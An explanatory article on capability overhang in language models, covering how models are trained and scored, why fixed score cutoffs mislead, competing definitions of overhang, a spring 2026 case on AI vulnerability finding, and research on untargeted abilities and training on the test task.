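# Capability overhang in language models: finding abilities nobody trained for, and why fixed score cutoffs mislead

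## How a language model is trained, tested and scored

Capability overhang is the gap between what an AI model can do when people draw out its abilities well and what anyone has so far seen it do or used it to do. The term mostly applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train these models towards a few very general goals, and the finished models can often do things nobody planned. A capability here means what a model can do on a defined kind of task under stated conditions, which include the prompt (the text a user or tester feeds in), the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing. This section explains how developers build a model and how a test turns its answers into a score, which helps show where unplanned capabilities come from and how a tester might notice one.

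### Pretraining

A language model assigns probabilities to text, an operation Lambert (2026) describes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token, given the tokens so far. To write a reply, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

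The model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network. At each position, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. The usual measure of error, the loss, is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is 1/2 and about 4.6 when p is 1/100. Pretraining produces a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

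### Post-training

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since web pages contain many lists of questions. Post-training turns the base model into something people can use, and it has two main parts.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from text the developer has chosen as examples of good behaviour, such as instructions with suitable replies or problems with worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring process gives each one a reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that received high rewards more likely. The reward may come from human preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code passes its tests.

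The Allen Institute for AI has published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so the share of training data used at each stage is public. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text. The models then trained on 100 billion tokens selected to improve their mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to learn to handle long documents. The last stage, post-training, consisted of fine-tuning on examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, which is less than 1 per cent of the total for the smaller,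 7-billion-parameter model.

That share understates the work that goes into post-training. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days to produce, including roughly nine days of post-training, much of it spent on repeated runs to find good settings. The stages also overlap, because the team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that earlier capability gains across the industry came mostly from larger models and more pretraining, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

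### Why the training goals name few abilities

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, and reinforcement learning teaches it to earn a reward. A developer can state either goal without mentioning grammar, chemistry or translation, but a model learns such abilities because they help it meet the goal. For example, to give a high probability to the right token after "37 × 24 =", a model must either have memorised that product or have some way of multiplying, and it cannot memorise every product that might turn up. *RLP* (2025) describes next-token prediction over large bodies of text as teaching models structure in grammar, meaning and usage that carries over to many tasks.

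Almost any task can also take the form of a text to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of a prompt that begins "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is" and leaves the model to finish the sentence. Its other example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could multiply two-digit numbers although its developers had not explicitly trained it to do so. (Text from the web contains a fair amount of arithmetic, so "not explicitly trained" is a weaker statement than it may sound.)

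Rewards can also strengthen habits that nobody asked for. When a checker scores only the final answer to a mathematics problem, the reward doesn't depend on the method used. If splitting the problem into steps or going back over a doubtful line helps the model reach the right answer, training can strengthen those habits, which may then be useful well outside mathematics.

Developers choose data and rewards to serve particular aims. Ettinger and colleagues list six broad ones: reasoning over long texts, calling external software functions, coding, following instructions, general chat and recall of knowledge. Companies that keep their training data private publish even less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, mentions AI-generated examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding, understanding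 of images and other media, safety and evaluation. It also mentions material from experienced professionals that represents real office work. Readers could not tell from such a summary whether OpenAI had aimed at a specific ability such as deciphering old handwriting.

Developers sometimes say they did not train a model specifically for an ability it has. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" in the model's *System Card* (2026), and thinks its skill in computer security probably reflects general gains in capability. Opus 5 did better on the company's security tests than the model it replaced, Claude Opus 4.8, but was well behind Anthropic's stronger Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it found.

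### Tests, items and scoring rules

Here, "test" means what researchers call an evaluation or a benchmark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that work on AI testing, defines an evaluation in its *Best Practice* (2026) guidance as a set of tasks presented to a model, and a test item as one question or problem within that set. A scoring rule determines whether each response counts as correct. The score is usually the fraction of items the model got right, so 0.74 means it got 74 per cent of them right.

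The scoring rule depends on the form of the question. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes how a tester can score a multiple-choice test by reading off the probability the model gives each option and counting the most probable one as its answer. When the model has to write its own answer, the tester compares the text with a reference answer, either word for word or by a measure of similarity. For long or varied answers, testers often have a second language model mark them against written criteria.

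These choices can change a score greatly. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two scoring methods on one multiple-choice test of computer security. The model Gemma-4 scored 86.6 per cent when the evaluator ranked the options by probability, and 45.7 per cent when the model wrote out its answer. Another model, Qwen3.6, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 59.2 per cent by probability and 85.9 per cent in writing. A score therefore depends on the prompt and the scoring rule as well as the model.

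### Chance level

The chance level of a test is the score that guessing would earn. In its standard form it depends only on the number of possible answers, as *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) notes, and with k equally likely options it is 1/k. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses both common kinds of test. One asks the model to choose between two story endings, which gives a chance level of 50 per cent. The reading and science questions have four options, which lowers it to 25 per cent. Open-ended questions have no list of options to guess from, so their chance level is usually close to zero.

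Ettinger and colleagues point out that small models often do no better than chance on mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions, which makes those scores useless for comparing small models. For their own small-scale experiments, they used a finer measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

### One attempt or several

Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same model may get an item right on one run and wrong on the next. Testers can get a steadier score by running each item several times and averaging the results. Another measure, pass@k, counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that pass@1 reflects what a user would get from a single query. With a larger k, the model also gets credit for correct answers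 that it produces only rarely.

If a model solves an item on 10 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57. Testers do not know the success rate in advance, so they generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is the probability that k answers drawn at random from the n include a correct one.

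*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) justifies scoring a model over several attempts on the grounds that it may fail a hard question once and still be able to solve it. But extra attempts also help a model that is guessing. On a four-option question, eight independent guesses include the right answer about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for one guess. The chance level of a test therefore has to be calculated for the number of attempts the tester allows.

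### The number of items

A test contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats those questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value. When questions are independent and each answer is either right or wrong, it is approximately √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of questions. A score of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.05 on 100 questions and about 0.025 on 400. The paper recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score.

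### A simple detection procedure

With these pieces in place, a tester might look for unplanned capabilities as follows:

1. List everything that the developer trained the model to do.
2. Run tests on everything else.
3. Call "emergent" any capability on which the model scores above 0.7.

The procedure is attractive because it needs only one model, works with existing tests, and gives a yes or no answer. Here "emergent" means roughly "present although nobody trained for it", one of several meanings the word has in research on language models. The 0.7 is a cutoff, a fixed score above which a result receives a label, and the procedure applies the same cutoff to every test.

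In this invented example, a tester has drawn up the list for a model and found three tests of capabilities that are not on it. The tester gives the model one attempt at each test item, with a plain prompt and no tools.

| Test | Form of question | Items | Chance level | Correct answers | Score | Above 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes/no | 50 | 0.50 | 37 | 0.74 | Yes |
| B | Four options | 200 | 0.25 | 110 | 0.55 | No |
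| C | Open answer | 200 | About 0 | 24 | 0.12 | No |

Only Test A scores above the cutoff, so only the capability it measures counts as emergent under this procedure. Later sections show why A is probably the wrong test to flag.

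## What capability overhang means

The word "overhang" has had several meanings in discussions of AI. It first referred to computing power that was available before software could make full use of it. By 2022 it also referred to undiscovered abilities in a finished model, and by 2026 OpenAI was using it for the gap between what AI products can do and what people do with them. Any of these gaps can grow while the others shrink, so a claim about "the overhang" is hard to assess until it is clear which one the speaker means.

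### Computing power waiting for software

The idea is older than the phrase. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, argued that computer hardware was far ahead of the theory of AI, so a breakthrough in theory could have sudden and very large effects because fast machines would already be there to run it. The phrase "hardware overhang" goes back at least to October 2010, when Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarised a conference talk that he and Carl Shulman had given the day before. The summary compares two things that might delay human-level AI.

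If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need roughly the most powerful computer its builders can afford. They will have little computing power left to run more copies, and further progress will wait for better chips. If software is the obstacle, chips will keep improving during the years it takes to find the right algorithms. Computers will then be far more powerful than one human-level AI requires, so its owners could immediately run many copies or a much faster version. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that AI delayed by hard software problems would bring a more abrupt change than AI that arrived early.

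Others soon picked up the term. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than the AI needed, according to *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011). *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, gives the standard definition: enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software.

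Usage has changed since then. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that researchers define the term in several ways and that the writer's friends gave different answers about its meaning. The post prefers to define it as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but mainly recommends avoiding the term or defining it every time.

In a capability overhang, people have a model but don't use it fully, either because they don't know how or because they aren't in the habit. This differs from a hardware overhang, in which the machines exist but the software does not.

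### Abilities nobody has found yet

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the term "capability overhang" for undiscovered abilities in the November 2022 newsletter *Import AI 310* (Clark, 2022). He was discussing a list of 137 abilities that had appeared as language models grew larger, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions on college medicine. Researchers knew about these abilities only because people had built tests for them. Clark saw no reason to think the tests covered every ability, and concluded that models were "far more capable than we think".

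The list is indirect evidence for that conclusion, because it compares large models with small ones, and an overhang is a gap within a single model. The stronger part of the argument is that a language model will attempt almost any task someone can put into words, and people have written tests for only a small share of those tasks.

Four months later, Clark applied the term to GPT-4, which could accept images and handle much longer texts than earlier OpenAI models. In *Import AI 321*, Clark (2023) argued that neither OpenAI nor the companies already building on GPT-4 knew the full extent of its abilities or possible misuses, and predicted that users would discover them together over the following years. This prediction is hard to check because developers often keep training a model after its release, so a use found a year later may depend on an update.

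An ability can stay hidden because nobody has tried the task, in which case an ordinary request will reveal it. It can also stay hidden after people have tried, because the model succeeds only with a particular prompt, a certain tool or many attempts. A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Elicitation means drawing out an ability the model already has, with prompts, examples, tools, more attempts or light fine-tuning.

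### Putting a number on the gap

For one model and one task, the size of the overhang is:

overhang = best score reachable within an elicitation budget − score in ordinary use

The elicitation budget covers whatever people spend to draw the ability out, including time, computing and expert help. If nobody has yet used the model for the task, the score in ordinary use counts as zero, and a plain request may be enough to reveal an overhang.

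Test C from the invented example shows how much the budget matters. The model answered 24 of the 200 open questions correctly with one attempt at each, for a score of 0.12. Suppose that it always solves 16 of the questions, solves another 80 on one attempt in ten, and never solves the other 104. That gives 16 + 8 = 24 correct answers in an average run. Suppose also that the tester can recognise a correct answer when one appears, as a programmer can when code passes its tests. The expected score then rises with the number of attempts:

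| Attempts per question | Expected score | Overhang |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The model is the same in every row. A tester who could run only two attempts per question would report almost no overhang, while one who could run fifty would report that the model can do four times as well as it first appeared to. With a better prompt or a tool, the model might also solve some of the 104 questions that it never solves with extra attempts alone.

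The budget also needs a limit. A language model gives almost every possible token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts and a perfect checker it would eventually produce the answer to nearly anything, as would a program that typed letters at random. Unlimited fine-tuning would at some point teach the model a new ability instead of drawing out an old one.

Anyone who calls an overhang "large" has to name the task, the budget and whose use counts as ordinary. A government worried about weapons might set the budget at what a determined attacker could spend, while an accountancy firm might set it at one afternoon of staff training. They could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both be right. Any measured overhang is also a minimum, because nobody can try every method within the budget.

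An overhang can close without any change to the model if ordinary use improves. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was compelling because of changes to Claude Code, the company's coding program. Claude Code is a harness, a program that gives the model tools and manages its work from step to step. When a harness improves, ordinary users get better results without learning anything about elicitation.

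### What people do with the tools

In January 2026, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* defined the term more broadly, as the gap between what AI tools can do and how a typical person uses them. The two meanings are easy to confuse. *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, a newsletter by a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, has a heading about "undiscovered abilities" but then describes the gap between what AI can do and what most people do with it.

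To measure the gap, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the text a model generates to work through a problem before replying. It calls this quantity "thinking capabilities", on the grounds that models usually reason for longer when people ask harder questions. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. The difference per message was almost threefold, so part of the gap comes from heavy users sending more messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many tokens as the median subscriber, although a few very heavy users could have raised the employee average.

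OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the measure is an "imperfect proxy" because it does not capture the true ceiling of what the tools can do. This limitation is serious because the sevenfold figure only compares users with other users. It does not measure the best score a model could reach or the score people get. If every subscriber doubled their use, the ratio would still be seven. The ratio also does not show whether the median user is missing anything, since a person who wants help with emails and recipes may have no use for long reasoning.

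Some of the report's other figures have the same weakness. For example, 19 per cent of active paying users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, had never used data analysis. The German technology news site heise online replied that these people may have no data to analyse. Its article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* also notes that countries use AI models from other companies, whose usage OpenAI cannot see, and that the figures do not show that heavier use makes a country more productive. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits AI would probably use more features and save more time even if the extra features contributed little.

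heise online calls the warning advertising, since OpenAI would be the main beneficiary of heavier use. A companion essay from the same month, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), supports that reading. It equates seven times more "thinking power" with seven times more computing power, which is a large part of what OpenAI sells. The essay also moves the definition again, to the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from it. A firm could use a model expertly and still capture little value, for instance if its competitors did the same and prices fell.

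The claim may be true, but OpenAI's interest in it is a reason to want a direct measure, such as the quality of people's finished work with and without the advanced features, which token counts don't show.

### A hard case: software vulnerabilities in spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of companies access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could search their own software for vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could use). In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at publicly recorded vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

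The rise in the number of vulnerabilities found may reflect a new ability, more spending on searches, or both. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model did not find entirely new classes of vulnerability. Amazon's cloud business said it was better than earlier models. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI was funding a programme of its own. Spending on AI searches for vulnerabilities therefore probably rose steeply in the same weeks as the count, and earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses if anyone had paid for the search.

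If the 2025 baseline is 100, the May figure is 362. Using the formula to divide the increase of 262 between overhang and new ability requires knowing how high the count would have gone if companies had spent the same money on the best earlier model. Nobody has published that figure. If it were, hypothetically, 300, then 200 points of the increase would be overhang in the earlier model and 62 would come from new ability. If it were 150, the split would be 50 and 212. Epoch AI found no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models.

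The security startup AISLE reported that even some small, openly available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is some evidence about what earlier models could do, but recognising a vulnerability can be much easier than finding it, especially if someone has already narrowed down where to look.

The other evidence comes from curl, a widely used code library for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on the code before Project Glasswing began. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. This fits the overhang explanation, since the new model added little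 where people had already used the old ones heavily. However, curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world and may have had few vulnerabilities left to find.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is better at finding vulnerabilities mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which weaknesses are serious. The evidence of a large advance is clearer for its skill at turning a known weakness into a working attack. Whether fewer false alarms amount to a new ability depends on what the budget includes. They make little difference to how many real vulnerabilities turn up if the budget covers only computing, but if it also covers the hours engineers spend checking reports, a team can confirm many more within the same budget.

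Much of the spring increase probably came from companies finally paying to use an ability the models already had, but the public evidence is not enough to estimate the share.

### How much overhang remains

In 2025, researchers disagreed about how much ability was still hidden in the best models. Some argued that the overhang had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had brought out most of the easily accessible ability, at least on the kinds of task that developers reward. They also treated results on those tasks as a rough upper limit for messier work, where success is hard to check. A cautious estimate would assume that better elicitation could raise a model's messy work to the standard of its coding, but no higher. Letting a model compute for much longer might match the next six to twelve months of progress, but it would cost too much for most purposes.

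Those who thought current models had many undiscovered abilities pointed out that most of the abilities now associated with GPT-3 were unknown when OpenAI released it, and that companies were putting far more effort into the next model than into exploring the last one. The sceptics asked for examples of tasks that current models failed but could be made to do. Their opponents replied that nobody could have listed such tasks three years earlier either, and that many had been found since.

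Reasoning models complicate the sceptics' case. Developers made them by applying more reinforcement learning to base models of a familiar kind, and the size of the improvement suggested that earlier post-training had left much of the base models' ability unused. This training reduced the overhang but was also evidence that it had been large, and another new method could bring a similarly surprising improvement. The proposed upper limit is also only as reliable as the comparison used to set it. A model's coding scores would be a poor guide to any abilities it may have picked up in pretraining that resemble nothing its developer rewards.

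One participant suggested a more direct test, which was to elicit the abilities of the best models from six, twelve or eighteen months earlier as fully as possible and see whether they match current ones. If the older models fell well short even with a generous budget, most of the progress since then would have come from new ability.

The disagreement matters for safety because some developers' commitments depend on test results. A company may promise to stop or add protections once a model shows a certain dangerous ability. If its tests draw out less than the model can do, the model may have that ability before a test detects it.

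By September 2026 the models were far stronger, and *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) argued that their abilities were "barely being used" and often poorly understood. Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the Wharton School, had asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a trailer for his new book. Without clear instructions, the model built an animated scene in Blender, a 3D modelling program that Mollick had not known it could operate. It also wrote a script, added voices and music, and delivered the film after 45 minutes.

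The example shows how little effort a user may need to discover an ability, since this one took a single request. It is weaker evidence of an ability that nobody knew about, because OpenAI may well have trained or tested the model on software of this kind. Mollick defines overhang as the gap between what models can do and "what almost anyone is doing with them", which is closer to OpenAI's definition. He also stresses that he chose the projects and knew enough about the subjects to see where the AI went wrong. That knowledge was part of the elicitation too, and a user without it might have got a worse film from the same model.

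Mollick and the sceptics of 2025 could both be right, since reinforcement learning may have made many abilities available on request while most people never ask for them.

Thompson connects the gap to the debate over slowing AI development, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for that month. Thompson accepts that the concern about safety is sincere, but argues that a slowdown would also suit the leading companies. Their models have improved so fast that several overhangs have built up, and slower progress would give the companies time to reduce them. Even during a slowdown, people would keep finding better prompts, tools and uses for existing models, so performance in everyday use could keep rising until the overhang was used up.

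## What it means that a capability was not trained for

The detection procedure in the first section starts from a list of everything the developer trained a model to do. An ability is either on the list or not, but training can prepare a model for a test to varying degrees. The model may have read the test's own questions, practised the same task on other questions, practised a similar task, or learned only the separate skills that the task combines. A developer could honestly say "not explicitly trained" in several of these cases, so a reader learns little from the phrase without knowing how closely the training resembled the test.

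An untargeted capability is an ability that the developer did not aim at when choosing training data, tasks and rewards. The model may still have practiced it during training. Web text contains a huge number of recipes, for example, so a model that learns to predict web text gets plenty of practice at writing them. GPT-3's two-digit multiplication was probably a similar case.

### A ladder of practice

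A model's practice can range from training on the test itself to no relevant practice at all. The middle column shows what each degree of practice would mean for two-digit multiplication.

| What training included | For a test of two-digit multiplication | A case from language models |
|---|---|---|
| The test's own questions | The line "37 × 24 = 888" | Copies of published tests in web text |
| The same task, with other questions | Thousands of other two-digit products | School mathematics problems |
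| Close relatives of the task | Long addition, multiplying by one digit | Multiple-choice questions from other tests |
| Only the component skills | Times tables, place value and adding, each on its own | Text that combines an unusual set of language skills |
| None of these | No numbers or counting at all | Hypothetical |

Copies of published tests appear in web text, so a model may be trained on the questions before it is tested on them, which researchers call contamination. According to the review of earlier work in *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of cheating by AI agents, paraphrased questions can get past programs that search for matching text, and data sets derived from a benchmark can pass on its content without repeating it exactly.

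Contamination does not always raise scores by much. *The Contamination Paradox* reports that scores rise with model size and with the number of copies of the test in the training text, but it also discusses a 2025 finding of little or no effect in "overtrained" models, which are trained on very large amounts of text for their size. Its explanation is that memorising a test depends on how much the model can store and how much memorising would reduce the training loss. Test questions in the training data are therefore a good reason to distrust a score, but they do not prove that the model memorised the answers.

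School mathematics is a clear case of practising the same task. GSM8K tests models on word problems that take several steps to solve, and two training collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, together contain about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning. A model trained on those collections may never have seen a GSM8K question, but it would be odd to call its skill at word problems untrained.

Results on HellaSwag, a common-sense test with four possible answers per question, show how training on closely related tests can matter. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) trained models on roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. This changed how the models compared with one another on HellaSwag. Much of what carried over was probably skill at choosing between listed options, which a multiple-choice test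 measures along with its subject.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give an example of a chatbot combining skills. They asked it for a couple of lines of text that would illustrate four skills at once: working out what a pronoun refers to, simple logic, simple physics and understanding sentiment. It wrote about a man watching a sunset. When they asked it to include hip-hop as well, it rewrote the scene with music. Probably few web documents, if any, were written to illustrate that combination, although nobody checked. The only physics in the text was the sun going down. Arora and Goyal add that chatbots did worse when the list included harder or rarer skills.

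Real examples of a capability with no related practice in training are difficult to find. A model that had trained only on text without numbers or counting, and then multiplied correctly the first time somebody asked, would qualify. But a model trained on trillions of tokens has practised some part of almost any task people can put into words. Arora and Goyal note that the tasks language models failed at in 2023 were usually very different from ordinary text, so a lack of related practice seems to have accompanied failure more often than surprising success.

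The ladder changes how to interpret the results of the three invented tests. Suppose a closer look at the training data reveals thousands of yes/no questions much like those in Test A, many four-option questions like those in Test B but on other subjects, and, for Test C, only the separate skills that its open questions combine. The procedure treated the three abilities alike because the developer's list named none of them. But the model's 24 correct answers on Test C, a score of 0.12, may need more explaining than its 37 on Test A, because it had practised questions much like Test A's but only the component skills for Test C.

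### Why to expect abilities that nobody targeted

Arora and Goyal offer a mathematical reason why combinations of skills should appear without training on each combination. They start by observing that understanding a single sentence can take several skills. Their example, from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a sentence in which city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To see that "they" means the councillors, a reader needs to understand pronouns and causes, and to know something about councils and demonstrations. Human readers are certain of the answer, so a model that gives each reading a probability of 1/2 incurs a loss that a better model could avoid.

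Some loss is unavoidable, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. Arora and Goyal call the rest excess loss, and their theory concerns what happens to a model's skills as the excess shrinks. It rests on three assumptions:

1. There is a fixed set of skills, and each passage of text requires a random selection of them.
2. Simple multiple-choice questions about a passage can show whether the model understood it, and errors on those questions closely follow the excess loss.
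3. Loss falls with scale as researchers have measured in earlier models. Under the formula they use, a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data has about half the excess loss.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on a small fraction θ of passages. Because each passage mixes skills at random, the mistakes cannot be concentrated on a large share of the skills. The theory then guarantees, for example, that for at least 80 per cent of skills, the model makes mistakes on at most 16 per cent of the passages that require that skill. The exact numbers depend on θ and on how many skills each passage requires.

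The argument extends to combinations of skills. If the passages are joined in random pairs, and a joined passage counts as a failure when the model makes a mistake in either half, the failure rate is at most 2θ. Each joined passage also requires twice as many skills, which one can treat as randomly chosen pairs. If a larger model has half the excess loss, this cancels the doubled failure rate, and the guarantee for single skills in the smaller model holds for pairs of skills in the larger one. Scaling up tenfold therefore extends the guarantee from single skills to pairs, a hundredfold to groups of four, and a thousandfold to groups of eight. The argument does not require the model to have seen each pair or group in training.

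The number of combinations a model must handle without practice depends on how many skills each combination contains. For 1,000 skills, there are 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6, or about 166 million, different triples. No developer could write exercises for that many combinations individually, but the training text might still contain them. Ten trillion tokens, cut into passages of 500 tokens, make 20 billion passages. The table shows how many passages there would be per combination if they were spread evenly and each passage used only as many skills as the combination contains.

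| Skills in the combination | Combinations of 1,000 skills | Average passages for each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | About 40,000 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | About 120 |
| 4 | About 41 billion | About 0.5 |
| 8 | About 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | Less than a billionth |

Real passages often use more skills than this, so each one provides training in many combinations. Some triples also appear constantly in real text, while others never appear. But even if every passage used 20 skills, the corpus could include only about one in ten thousand of the possible groups of eight. Arora and Goyal's own illustration has 10,000 skills and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Under their assumptions, the model would be proficient at most groups of eight, even though almost none of them appeared in its training data.

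The count is an argument against the view that language models only repeat what was in their training text. If a model can handle even a tenth of the possible groups of eight, it must have learned to combine skills in ways that the text did not show. But the theory guarantees this ability only if skills mix at random. In real text they cluster, so legal vocabulary appears with legal reasoning much more often than with cookery. Arora and Goyal extend the theory to several clusters of text, but cannot predict how quickly a model improves within each. They also do not say what the skills are, so nobody can count them in a real corpus.

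The theory guarantees competence only on text of the same general kind as the training text, and even there a model may still fail to learn many combinations of skills. It gives no reason to expect success at a task unlike anything in the corpus. Within those limits, one should expect a larger model to combine familiar skills in new ways, including ways its developer did not list.

### Practice that a task list can miss

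Sometimes an ability looks new because a model has had practice that its testers did not know about. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues study "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of a test's tasks when training a model. They distinguish it from training on the test's own questions and regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. For example, some developers add question-and-answer material to pretraining, and the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to resemble test tasks.

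Choosing training data by benchmark score can have a similar effect. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of pretraining data partly by training models on different mixtures and comparing their benchmark scores. This steers the model towards the tests even if the team never writes a practice question, and an outsider searching the data for practice exercises could miss it.

The study measured the effect in 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. It used GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention such practices. The researchers modelled each score as

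A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing used in pretraining, r is the chance level, and N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one. The number c marks the amount of computing (on the log scale) at which scores begin to rise above chance, and α is how fast they rise after that. The quantity of interest is θ (unrelated to the θ in Arora and Goyal's theory), which gives the newer models' lead over older models that used the same amount of computing.

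To equalise the models, the researchers gave them all the same extra practice before testing. They used the set of 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and the 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Each model went through its practice set three times. The researchers also used two more multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school-level questions). They ran the multiple-choice tests in a second form too, without showing the model a list of options. In this form, the model's answer was the option to which it gave the highest probability as a continuation.

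| Test | Gap between newer and older models, in points | Gap without a list of options | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | Not applicable | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The large gaps between newer and older models nearly vanish after equal practice, which helps the older models much more. On the three multiple-choice tests, the gaps also nearly vanish when the models do not have to pick from a list. This suggests that newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not know much more than older models of the same scale. Memorising MMLU would not easily explain why newer models also led on ARC and HellaSwag only when those tests were given as multiple choice.

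As a check, the researchers gave some older models practice on the task. These models pulled ahead of the other older models by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Further practice for all of them cut the gap to 0.6 points on both tests. Extra practice is therefore enough to produce a lead similar to that of the newer models, although this does not prove that it was the only difference between newer and older models.

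Equal practice also changed the scale at which the ability seemed to emerge. Without it, older models stayed near chance on MMLU until their pretraining used about 10²² computing operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After practice on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of the much smaller Pythia 410M. An ability that had seemed to appear only in large models was therefore within reach of models that had used some twenty times less computing. Scores also rose more regularly with computing. A straight line on a logarithmic scale explained 63 per cent of the variation before practice and 95 per cent after it.

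It is less clear whether the smaller models already had the ability. On MMLU, some probably knew answers that they could not express by choosing a letter, so practice with the format would count as elicitation. On GSM8K, three passes through 600,000 examples could easily teach a model something new. The method makes comparisons between models fairer, but it does not distinguish teaching a new ability from eliciting an existing one. The evidence also comes from models of modest size by current standards.

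### Learning from the prompt

A model can also learn a task after training, from instructions or worked examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a tester might invent a rule for sorting nonsense words, show the model six sorted words and ask it to sort a seventh. Training could not have included the rule, so the model has to infer it from the six examples.

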